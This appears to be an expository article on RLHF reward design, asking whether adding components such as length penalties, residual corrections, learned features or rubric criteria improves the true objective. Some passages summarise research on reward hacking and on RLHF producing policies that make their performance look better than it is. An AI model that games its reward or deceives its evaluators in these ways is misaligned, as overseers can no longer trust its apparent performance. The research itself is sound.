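# Building a reward model one component at a time, and whether each addition improves the true objective

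## What a reward component is and what counts as an improvement

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's outputs so that training can push the system toward higher-scoring ones. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, though people can usually tell which of two answers is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method, known as RLHF. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions, collect human comparisons of answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then train the language model to score well.

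The reward seldom stays a single score. Designers add a length penalty when the trained system writes too much, or a relevance check when it drifts off the question. It is hard to tell whether such an addition helps, because training maximizes a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true objective. The true objective is what the designers want from the trained system, whether or not they can measure it.

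### From comparisons to a score

An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses to it, and picks the better one. The reward model has to turn many such choices into a function r(x, y) that gives any response y a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that an item wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. With each strength written as the exponential of a score, the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B is

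P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

To fit the function, developers usually take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number, and train both to minimize the average of −log P(chosen over rejected), which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to this loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds 2.13, so confident mistakes add the most. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation of human preferences. The form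 cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three numbers have that order.

### Training a policy against the score

The system under training is the policy, written π(y|x): a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training starts from a reference policy π₀, normally the instruction-following model, and the standard objective rewards high scores while charging for departures from that starting point:

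maximize (average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average, over responses that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Developers include this penalty because the starting model has abilities worth keeping, and because the reward model is at best a proxy that hard optimization can exploit.

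This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and divide by the total Z(x), so that the results sum to one:

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so q maximizes the objective. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and differ by one point of reward, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely as the other under q at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under q, whatever its score.

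Practical methods only approach this optimum. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It is simple but weak, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI points out that reaching 10 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) would take an n of around 60,000. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy itself. It raises the probability of responses that score above a learned forecast of the reward, lowers the probability of those that score below it, and removes the incentive to move any probability far from its old value in one update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works in much the same way, but instead of using a learned forecast, it compares each response's reward with the average and spread of rewards for a group of responses to the same prompt.

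### Components and the growing reward

A component is one part of a proxy reward. It may be a learned model, a hand-written feature, a penalty or a written criterion, and it gives each response a score c(x, y). Write r₁ for the reward with one component, r₂ for the reward with two, and rₖ for the reward with k, so that the growing reward is a sequence r₁, r₂, ..., rₖ. The rule that turns the separate scores into one training signal is the aggregation. Its simplest form is a weighted sum:

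rₖ(x, y) = rₖ₋₁(x, y) + wₖ · cₖ(x, y)

For example, r₁ might be a preference model fitted to comparisons, r₂ might subtract 0.01 points for every word beyond 300, and r₃ might add a point when a checker finds that the response addresses the question. The components can also all be simple rules. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained a model on prompts with two instructions, such as to begin the response with a verb, and one version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed.

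When the reward is a weighted sum, the best policy for rₖ is the best policy for rₖ₋₁ with each response's probability multiplied by exp(wₖcₖ/β) and then rescaled, because exp((rₖ₋₁ + wₖcₖ)/β) is the product of exp(rₖ₋₁/β) and exp(wₖcₖ/β). A component that gives every response to a prompt the same score therefore changes nothing on that prompt. A component that looks mild can change the policy drastically. At β = 0.1, the length penalty above makes a 400-word response about 22,000 times less likely, relative to a 300-word response, than under the best policy for r₁.

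### A target that designers see only in part

Designers add components because they can observe only part of the true objective, so some of what they value goes unscored. Shang and colleagues note that rewards for mathematical reasoning usually leave the intermediate steps unchecked, and rewards for code are based on unit tests, which cover only some of the ways a program can fail.

Judges may also see only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically, assuming a human who judges by what the system probably did, given the visible part. It proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, spends effort on making an impression, or does both. If we know exactly what the judges could not see, the feedback determines the underlying reward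 up to a constant in some settings, but in other realistic settings it leaves an ambiguity that more feedback of the same kind cannot remove.

Other outcomes happen too late to be included in the reward. It takes years to learn whether pension advice was good, and a program that passes its tests today may turn out months later to be almost impossible to modify. An annotator comparing two responses can only guess at these outcomes.

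A partial measure can work well enough until someone optimizes it. OpenAI quotes Goodhart's law, which comes from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When people write answers without thinking about length, the longer ones may well be better because they contain more detail. If length is rewarded, the extra words become padding. The measure was linked to the goal in responses that nobody had selected by that measure, and selecting by it changes which responses there are.

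Random noise alone can produce a mild form of Goodhart's law, called "regressional", which *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used to analyse reward models. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus independent noise, and the true value and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. A response that scores four points above average on the proxy is then only two points above average in true value, on average, because selecting for a high proxy score favours lucky noise as much as quality. The true value still rises, at half the rate of the proxy. In overoptimization, which several experiments have recorded, the true value falls while the proxy rises, and this requires the errors to be concentrated among the highest-scoring responses.

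### Three meanings of "the addition improved the reward"

When a team moves from r₁ to r₂ and reports an improvement, it may mean that r₂ fits the collected judgements better, with a lower average loss on the comparisons used to build it. This claim is the easiest to check, and it is almost guaranteed to hold. If the team chooses the new component's weight w₂ by minimizing the loss on those same comparisons, the loss cannot go up, because setting w₂ to zero gives back r₁. Even a component made of random numbers would usually lower the loss a little.

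A more demanding claim is that r₂ ranks unseen pairs better, meaning that it more often gives the preferred response the higher score on comparisons not used in fitting. Random numbers do not reliably pass this test. The test requires labelled responses but no policy training, and public benchmarks work this way. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, a reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

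The designers' real concern is whether the policy trained on r₂ does better by the true objective than the policy trained on r₁. Write J(π) for the average true value of a policy's responses and πₖ for the policy trained on rₖ. The marginal effect of the k-th component is

J(πₖ) − J(πₖ₋₁)

with the same reference policy, prompts, algorithm, β and amount of training on both sides. Neither a better fit nor a better ranking is a marginal effect, though both are much easier to measure. The marginal effect takes at least two training runs, and *PoEM* (2026) describes such runs as expensive, sometimes unstable, and due again every time the reward changes. Its proposed remedy is to predict the outcome for a new reward by combining policies that developers have already trained on other rewards. Wen and colleagues add that a disappointing policy does not reveal whether the reward or the optimizer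 was at fault. J itself is also out of reach, so experiments usually replace it with a gold reward, a stronger reward model or judge that plays the part of the truth.

How well a gain in ranking accuracy predicts a gain in the policy depends a good deal on the optimization method. Wen and colleagues built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, and used each in turn as the gold reward for the others. They compared accuracy with the share of the attainable gain that the resulting policy achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-n results across 113 reward models. They also tested 17 reward models with PPO. Very low scores went with weak policies, but reward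 models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, and some top scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

Part of the gap arises because best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, while PPO and GRPO also respond to how far apart the scores lie. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore the best possible one for best-of-n, but not necessarily for PPO or GRPO. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that when a reward model barely separates the responses a policy is likely to give, training must be slow, however correct the ranking. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given gain grows as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop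 in variance raises the bound tenfold. They also squeezed a gold reward's scores together without changing their order. A policy trained on these scores improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. In longer runs, however, the less accurate rewards stopped helping sooner, and the gold reward could start to fall.

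The type of error matters too. Shang and colleagues show that a wrong score does little harm if the response still scores below the policy's current average, or if the policy almost never produces it. Marking down a common but mediocre response can even speed up progress, because training otherwise tends to settle on such responses. When they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, the correlation between reward model accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.37, for reward models that write out their reasoning before a verdict. However, the accuracies of those models all lay between 73 and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

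These studies mostly compare whole reward models, and none of the correlations measures the marginal effect of adding a component. They show that a gain of a few points in accuracy is weak evidence that a component improves the true objective, especially under PPO or GRPO. Razin and colleagues also found, in theory and in experiments, that the best reward model for one starting policy can be a poor choice for another. The same must be true of components. For example, a length penalty that helps a wordy policy may do nothing for a terse one.

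## Training each new reward model on what the earlier ones miss

Designers usually add a length penalty after noticing a particular fault in the trained system. Statisticians have a more systematic way to produce the next component, called forward stagewise additive modelling, in which they fit it to the errors that the existing components leave. Boosting, a close relative that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, combines many weak predictors into an accurate one. *Stagewise Adaptive Boosting* (2026) describes it as repeatedly fitting weak predictors to the current residuals. A residual is the observed judgement minus what the existing components predict. If 60% of annotators prefer a response and the components predict 100%, the residual is −0.4.

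Each round has the same steps:

1. Freeze the models trained so far.
2. Compute the residual for every training comparison.
3. Train a new model to predict the residuals.
4. Choose the weight for the new model that lowers the loss most, and add it.
5. Measure the loss on a validation set, a group of comparisons kept out of training, and stop when that loss no longer falls.

Methods in this family differ mainly in how they set the weight of each new term. According to *A General Framework for Fast Stagewise Algorithms* (2014), gradient boosting and forward stagewise regression pick the next term in the same way, but gradient boosting searches for a good weight while forward stagewise regression takes a small step. *Least Angle Regression* mentions a variant that also adjusts the terms already in the model.

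### Two rounds by hand

Suppose ten annotators each compare the two responses in pairs A, B and C. Nine prefer the first response in pair A, six in pair B and two in pair C. A component counts as 1 on a pair if it scores the first response higher, and as 0 otherwise. The prediction is a weighted average of these ones and zeros, with weights that add up to one.

In round one, component c₁ predicts the majority preference on every pair. Its mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04)/3 = 0.07. No single component can do better, because each prediction has to be 0 or 1.

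The largest residuals are now in pairs B and C. A second component, c₂, agrees with c₁ on pair A and reverses c₁'s predictions on the other two. With weight w on c₂ and 1 − w on c₁, the combined predictions for pairs A, B and C are 1, 1 − w and w. The prediction for pair B is exact when w is 0.4, and the one for pair C is exact when w is 0.2, so the best compromise is 0.3.

| Pair | Share preferring the first response | c₁ | Residual after round one | c₂ | Prediction after round two | Residual after round two |
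|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The mean squared error has dropped from 0.07 to 0.01. On its own, c₂ ranks the less popular response higher in two pairs out of three, so it is useful only as a correction to c₁.

### What a falling training loss guarantees

Boosting is attractive partly because it comes with a guarantee, which is easy to derive for a plain weighted sum and squared error. Adding a new component with the best weight multiplies the sum of squared residuals by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the list of residuals and the list of the component's outputs. ρ is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. If ρ is at least 0.3 for every component, each round removes at least 9% of the remaining loss, and less than a tenth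 of the original loss is left after 25 rounds. AdaBoost, Freund and Schapire's original algorithm, also builds a weighted sum in stages. *AdaBoost and Forward Stagewise Regression are First-Order Convex Optimization Methods* (2013) derives bounds on how many base models it takes to get a "reasonable" fit to the data.

The components are trained on judgements that the team collected from annotators, so the residuals mix real preferences that the components have missed, random disagreement, and mistakes that the annotators share. The algorithm cannot separate these. If annotators overrate long answers, the residuals include that bias, and later rounds will reproduce it more and more exactly while the loss keeps falling.

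Early stopping deals with random errors, because noise in the training comparisons doesn't recur in the validation set. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reported that, for an ordinary reward model, training loss fell faster on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences than on the rest, while validation loss rose. The usual rule is to keep the number of components that gave the lowest validation loss, though a validation set becomes a less reliable check the more a team reuses it. Early stopping can't detect a bias that the validation judges share with the training judges, or errors on responses that appear only after a policy has trained on the new reward.

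### An ensemble that reproduces divided votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) applies the stagewise method to reward models for language models, aiming to preserve the disagreement among annotators that a single reward tends to erase. For example, a Bradley-Terry model can represent a 60–40 split with a score gap of 0.41. A policy initially indifferent between the two responses would then favour the popular one by 60 to 40 at β = 1, but by 98 to 2 at β = 0.1.

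Their remedy is an ensemble of k components with weights α₁, ..., αₖ that add up to one. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, let p\* be the fraction of annotators who prefer y₁, and let p̂ be the total weight of the components that score y₁ higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p\*)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from the base policy. In the worked example, c₁ and c₂ together reach an ε of 0.01. The definition uses only the order in which each component ranks the responses and ignores the size of the score gap.

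The first component trains on the vote shares themselves, where most reward models train on the majority's choice. Each later component cⱼ then trains on the residual uⱼ, the observed share minus the current ensemble's prediction, by minimizing

average of (uⱼ − σ(cⱼ(x, y₁) − cⱼ(x, y₂)))², with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The earlier components stay frozen, but after each round the procedure uses the training data to re-optimize the weight given to every component. It can stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the validation loss stops improving.

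The sigmoid σ in the loss always lies between 0 and 1, but the residuals it has to match can be negative. In the example, they are −0.1, −0.4 and +0.2. The sigmoid can get no closer than 0 on pairs A and B, though it can match 0.2 on pair C. Any value below one half means that c₂ scores the second response higher. Taken literally, the loss therefore favours a c₂ that ranks the first response lower in all three pairs, including pair C, where the prediction needed to rise. The best ensemble with such a c₂ has a mean squared error of 0.028 instead of 0.01.

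Halpern and colleagues see negative residuals as extra pressure on the new component to move toward the vote shares. A better defence of the loss is that the data are symmetric. If the two responses swap places, the residual uⱼ changes sign and σ becomes 1 − σ. Averaged over both orders, the loss is smallest at σ = ½ + uⱼ, which is above one half exactly when the residual is positive. The definition draws both responses from the same base policy, so either order is equally likely, and the loss should push σ in the right direction on average. The loss is still a heuristic, and the paper's theorems do not cover it.

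### How many components, and how much data

One of those theorems shows that a calibrated ensemble can be small. If we pick k annotators at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k, the number who prefer y₁ on any pair follows a binomial distribution, so the expected squared error of p̂ is p\*(1 − p\*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The same bound holds for the average over all pairs, and at least one choice of annotators must do as well as the average choice. About 1/(4ε) components are therefore enough to keep the average squared error at or below ε. For example, 5 components are enough for an ε of 0.05 and 25 for an ε of 0.01, however many annotators there are.

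The proof doesn't show how to find the ensemble, because nobody can observe an annotator's full reward function. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares. They therefore use the stagewise procedure.

Another theorem limits how far the training error can stray from the error on the whole population, apart from a constant that comes from asking only a few annotators about each pair. For N comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every k-component ensemble is at most

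√(2d′ · log(eN/d′)/N) + √(log(1/δ)/(2N)), where d′ = 20(d + 1)k · log(2(d + 1)k)

Here e is about 2.718, and d measures one component's flexibility as the largest number of comparisons for which it could produce every possible combination of rankings. Since d′ grows slightly faster than k, each added component loosens the bound unless the amount of data also grows. The bound's numerical value is of little use at this scale. If a component trains only a linear layer on the 4,096 values that the language model Llama-3-8B uses to represent a text, d can be as large as 4,096, which makes d′ about 740,000 for a single component, while the four datasets in the experiments have only about 297,000 pairs altogether.

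### What the experiments measured

Halpern and colleagues trained eight components on each of four datasets, starting every component from a version of Llama-3-8B. MultiPref has 9,413 pairs with four human annotators per pair, HelpSteer2 has 21,000 pairs with three to five, and a subset of Reddit TL;DR has 3,217 pairs of summaries with an average of between seven and eight. PersonalLLM has 263,256 pairs, but they were annotated by ten other reward models instead of people.

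The benchmark was the lowest error that any single deterministic reward could achieve, like the 0.07 in the worked example. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of just two to four components had lower error than this on all four datasets, so a few imperfect rankings together reproduced divided votes better than a perfect majority ranking could. The gains tapered off at around six components.

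This floor applies only to a reward that predicts 0 or 1. A single Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% on a pair that divides voters if its score gap is read as a probability, so beating the floor does not show that several components forecast votes better than one. The case for the ensemble depends on the effect of strong optimization afterwards, which turns a small score gap into a near-certain choice.

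Halpern and colleagues envisage training a separate policy on each component. A system could then show users answers from all the policies, choose the policy that fits a user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the weights. This gives a mixture of policies, whereas with the growing reward rₖ of the previous section, one policy maximizes a sum of component scores. The sum need not be calibrated even when the mixture is. Suppose that on pair B, c₁ favours the first response by one point and c₂ favours the second by four. The weighted sum is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so a policy trained on it would be pushed toward the second response, which only 40% of annotators prefer. The size of these scores doesn't affect the ensemble's calibration, which depends only on how each component ranks the two responses.

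Halpern and colleagues did not train a policy in these experiments. To test whether the components differed, they had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, using best-of-n selection as a substitute for fine-tuning. The rankings differed noticeably, though least on Reddit TL;DR. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five components all ranked a cautious answer first, but the answers varied in length and emphasis. Calibration to annotators' votes improved, but it is unknown how adding a second or a sixth component affects the true objective.

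### Corrections inside a single reward

Two other lines of work do train a policy on a sum and score it by the true objective, in simulations where the researchers know what that is. Both start from an existing reward r₁ and learn a correction c₂ from comparisons, placing the sum inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = σ(r₂(A) − r₂(B)), where r₂ = r₁ + c₂

Adding c₂'s score to r₁'s before applying the sigmoid avoids the mismatch between residuals, which can be negative, and the sigmoid's output, which is always positive. If r₁ scores one response two points above another, it predicts an 88% preference for that response. To lower this to 60%, c₂ must add −1.59 points to the gap, which it can do because its contribution can be negative. Training still follows the residual, because the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is the predicted preference share minus the observed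 share.

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) applied this form to robot control. Its r₁ was a simple hand-written rule, a function written by GPT-5, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. A scripted teacher used the true reward, which the learner could not see, to make the comparisons. On two manipulation tasks, policies trained on r₁ alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while policies trained on r₁ + c₂ reached 100%. This difference is close to the marginal effect of adding c₂, but c₂ kept learning from new comparisons as the policy changed, so the gain reflects both the added component and the continuing feedback.

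Freezing the first component also mattered. On a button-pressing task, fine-tuning the reward inferred from demonstrations got stuck at 20% success, but keeping it fixed and adding a correction led to 100%. The correction even overcame an r₁ with its sign reversed. The method depends on accurate comparisons. When the teacher mislabelled 10% of the button-pressing comparisons, the policy with the hand-written r₁ still succeeded 98.8% of the time, but at 15% this fell to 46%. A method that learned the whole reward from comparisons succeeded 16% and 2.3% of the time at those error rates. Five volunteers also supplied 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the residual method again learned faster.

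The same additive form did far less well when the starting reward could be exploited. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used four simulations with flawed rewards and included the method of Cao and colleagues as a baseline. In one simulation, a reward for high average speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that no one else can merge. The baseline chose comparisons on which its reward models were most uncertain, but even a large number of these did not provide enough guidance to repair the reward.

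Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, collects different comparisons. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a second, supplied policy, which need not be good, so the comparisons cover whatever the current reward encourages. It then refits a single correction to all the comparisons so far, so the number of components stays at two. The loss penalizes changes to the scores of pairs that r₁ already ranks correctly. When r₁ ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one. Both penalties fade over the rounds in case r₁ has other kinds of error.

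Policies trained on the repaired rewards matched or beat every baseline on the true reward in all four simulations, averaged over three runs. Replacing the special loss with an ordinary preference loss made the results worse and less stable. Several baselines oscillated or declined as they received more comparisons, because small changes in a reward can greatly change the resulting policy. So a better fit to more comparisons sometimes came with a worse policy, even though the simulated comparisons were based on the true reward with only random noise added.

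Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the true objective, which boosting does not offer. Once a further round no longer changes the trained policy, that policy does at least as well on the true objective as the supplied one. This assumes that preferences are noiseless and reflect how far each behaviour falls short of the best possible one, and that the comparisons cover everything the two policies do. These conditions are demanding, and the guarantee also requires the trained policy to be optimal for the repaired reward. Training for longer on a finished reward maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but performance eventually deteriorated in the insulin-treatment simulation.

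Developers can also learn from a reward model's failures without adding a component. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for responses that the current model scores above an ordinary answer but that are probably poor, since they lie far from its training data. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, marks the suspect response as the worse one, and trains a new model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found such responses. The final reward is a single model, so there are no component weights to choose, but each repair requires retraining the whole model.

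## Adding features and written criteria that people find missing

A model fitted to residuals can correct a reward without anyone knowing what the correction represents. More often, designers add a component after someone sees the trained system do something wrong and identifies what the reward leaves out. People can read and dispute this component, and it can take little data to build because someone has already identified what a fitted model would have to infer. However, designers can add components this way only for faults that someone notices and can describe.

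### Detecting that a feature is missing

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The arm's reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers, such as the distance from the table, computed from the positions of the arm and nearby objects. No feature concerns laptops, so the arm carries the cup over one, and a person pushes the arm aside.

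The software first has to decide whether its existing features can explain the push. It assumes that people tend to choose corrections with a high reward, though not reliably:

P(correction) = exp(b · R(correction)) / (sum of exp(b · R) over all possible corrections)

The number b measures how well the reward R accounts for what the person does. (Bobu and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the β that sets the divergence penalty in policy training.) When b is zero, every correction is equally likely, and when b is large, the person nearly always picks the best one. The weights inside R are uncertain too, so the software updates a joint probability distribution over the weights and b.

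Suppose height is the only feature, and the person can push the arm down, sideways or up. These pushes have rewards of 1, 0 and −1 if lower is better, and −1, 0 and 1 if higher is better. If both cases are equally plausible, a downward push has a probability of 0.44 at b = 2 and 0.33 at b = 0, so seeing one raises the estimate of b. No preference about height explains a sideways push, which has a probability of 0.12 at b = 2 and 0.33 at b = 0, so seeing one lowers the estimate.

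If the estimate of b is above a threshold, the software uses the push to adjust its existing weights; if it is below, the software treats a feature as missing. The test can handle a slightly clumsy correction, because a push that is mostly downward still fits a preference for low heights. But it can't distinguish a missing feature from a complete slip, as when someone means to press the arm down and knocks it sideways. Raising the threshold causes more needless requests for teaching, while lowering it makes the software adjust the wrong weights more often.

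### Teaching the feature and refitting the weights

The robot then asks the person for feature traces, which are movements along which the missing feature steadily decreases. For the laptop, the person places the end of the robot's arm directly above it, where the feature is strongest, and moves the arm away until the distance seems comfortable. They repeat this from different heights and in different directions.

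Every state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later state, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula, with feature values in place of reward scores. The formula treats the order as probable, not certain, so small wobbles in a trace do little damage. The training data also include ties between the starting points of different traces and between their end points, which put all the traces on one scale. Ten traces provide about 7,500 comparisons in all.

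The new feature enters the reward with a weight of zero. The software then goes back to the push that it could not explain and updates the weight:

new weight = old weight − α · (feature total on the corrected path − feature total on the planned path)

Here, a positive weight penalizes a feature. If the push lowers the laptop total from 12 to 5 and the step size α is 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.7. The software changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most, then plans a new path. After teaching, that feature is the new one.

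### Experiments with an arm and with twelve users

Bobu and colleagues taught a physical arm with seven joints six features, including distance from the table, keeping the cup upright, distance from a laptop, and keeping away from a person, especially in front of them. An expert supplied 20 traces for most features and 40 for the two hardest. On 10,000 test positions, many of them far from any trace, the learned features had small errors compared with an untrained network, and most improved with more traces. The network learned only the general shape of a feature for not passing between two objects. When it received both positions and orientations as inputs, it tended to pick up accidental correlations, so the reported results use only one or the other, and somebody had to know which one the missing feature depended on.

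They then ran three tasks in which the true reward gave equal weight to one known feature and one missing feature, and no weight to a second known feature. The rival method learned a reward from demonstrations of the whole task, using the same known features and more data points. The reward learned from feature traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data. It also produced paths that scored better on the true reward for 100 randomly chosen pairs of start and goal positions. Since both methods tried to make up for the missing feature, the result shows that traces are more informative than demonstrations. Measuring the marginal effect of the new feature would require a comparison with the old reward.

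The user study had 12 participants aged 18 to 30, all with a technical background and 11 of them men. Because of the pandemic, they moved a simulated arm with a cursor. After practising on one feature, each participant gave ten traces for each of three other features. The errors in the users' features were much smaller than those in random features and not statistically significantly different from those in expert-taught features (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built on the users' features also beat the demonstration method, but an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights.

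A later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), extends the method to rewards that people teach from scratch, one feature at a time. The method usually beat learning from demonstrations in this setting too, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

The experimenters told participants which features to teach, so the participants did not have to discover any themselves. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as they would when stepping in to correct a robot. They add that some missing features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for anyone to know how to demonstrate.

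### Criteria drawn from pairs of responses

Designers of language models can describe the missing feature in words. A rubric is a list of written criteria for a prompt, and a judge model marks each one as met or not met. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

r(x, y) = (sum of wᵢ · Vᵢ(x, y)) / (sum of wᵢ)

where Vᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it does not. Each criterion is a component, and adding one takes only a sentence.

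According to *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), rubrics written before training tend to list what a good answer contains and neglect what it should avoid. In the paper's example, the rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility still gets full marks.

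OnlineRubrics adds criteria while the policy trains. For each prompt, it pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the reference policy or the policy from the previous step. A language model lists differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria, which are added to the human-written ones before the next update.

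Rezaei and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the additions. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of another system, the win rate was 46.4% with the fixed human rubrics alone, 54.0% with additions using the reference policy as control, and 55.0% with additions using the previous policy. In the same order, the win rates on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, were 52.4%, 55.7% and 56.5%, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 36.2%, 37.6% and 38.1%.

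These comparisons come close to measuring a marginal effect, though on benchmarks rather than the true objective. However, length accounts for much of the AlpacaEval gain. Corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, the win rate was 28.2% for the untrained model, 28.0% with the fixed rubrics, and 31.5% and 30.4% with the additions. The source of the criteria also mattered. Adding the same general requirements to every prompt lowered the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate to 44.4%, and criteria drawn from single responses instead of pairs raised it only to 48.1%.

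Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria by bounding the error in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy. They assume that the true objective is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria and that the rubric contains some of these with the correct weights. The error is then at most the total absolute weight of the missing criteria times a factor that depends on the policy. The same argument covers a criterion added with the wrong weight. If its true weight is w and it is added with weight v, its contribution to the bound changes from |w| to |w − v|. For a positive w, the bound shrinks only if v lies between 0 and 2w. Adding a criterion that the designers do not value always raises the bound.

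### Criteria that separate the best responses

Another approach refines the rubric before training, using responses better than those the policy usually produces. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that mistakes among the highest-scoring responses matter most. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the reference policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, about 63% of the optimal policy's responses score above 0.9.

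GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The procedure uses this rubric to score a pool of responses from stronger models, then asks GPT-4.1 what distinguishes the top two. GPT-4.1's answer becomes a new or revised criterion, and the process repeats. In one example, two responses about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the response must call for urgent imaging.

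Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on each version of the rubric. In the table, "good" responses come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row uses responses from a wider range of excellent models. Accuracy is the share of pairs of strong responses that the rubric ranks in the same order as GPT-4.1, with ties counted as errors. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B on medical prompts, and HealthBench is a medical benchmark with its own expert-curated rubrics.

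| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Accuracy on strong responses | Medical win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

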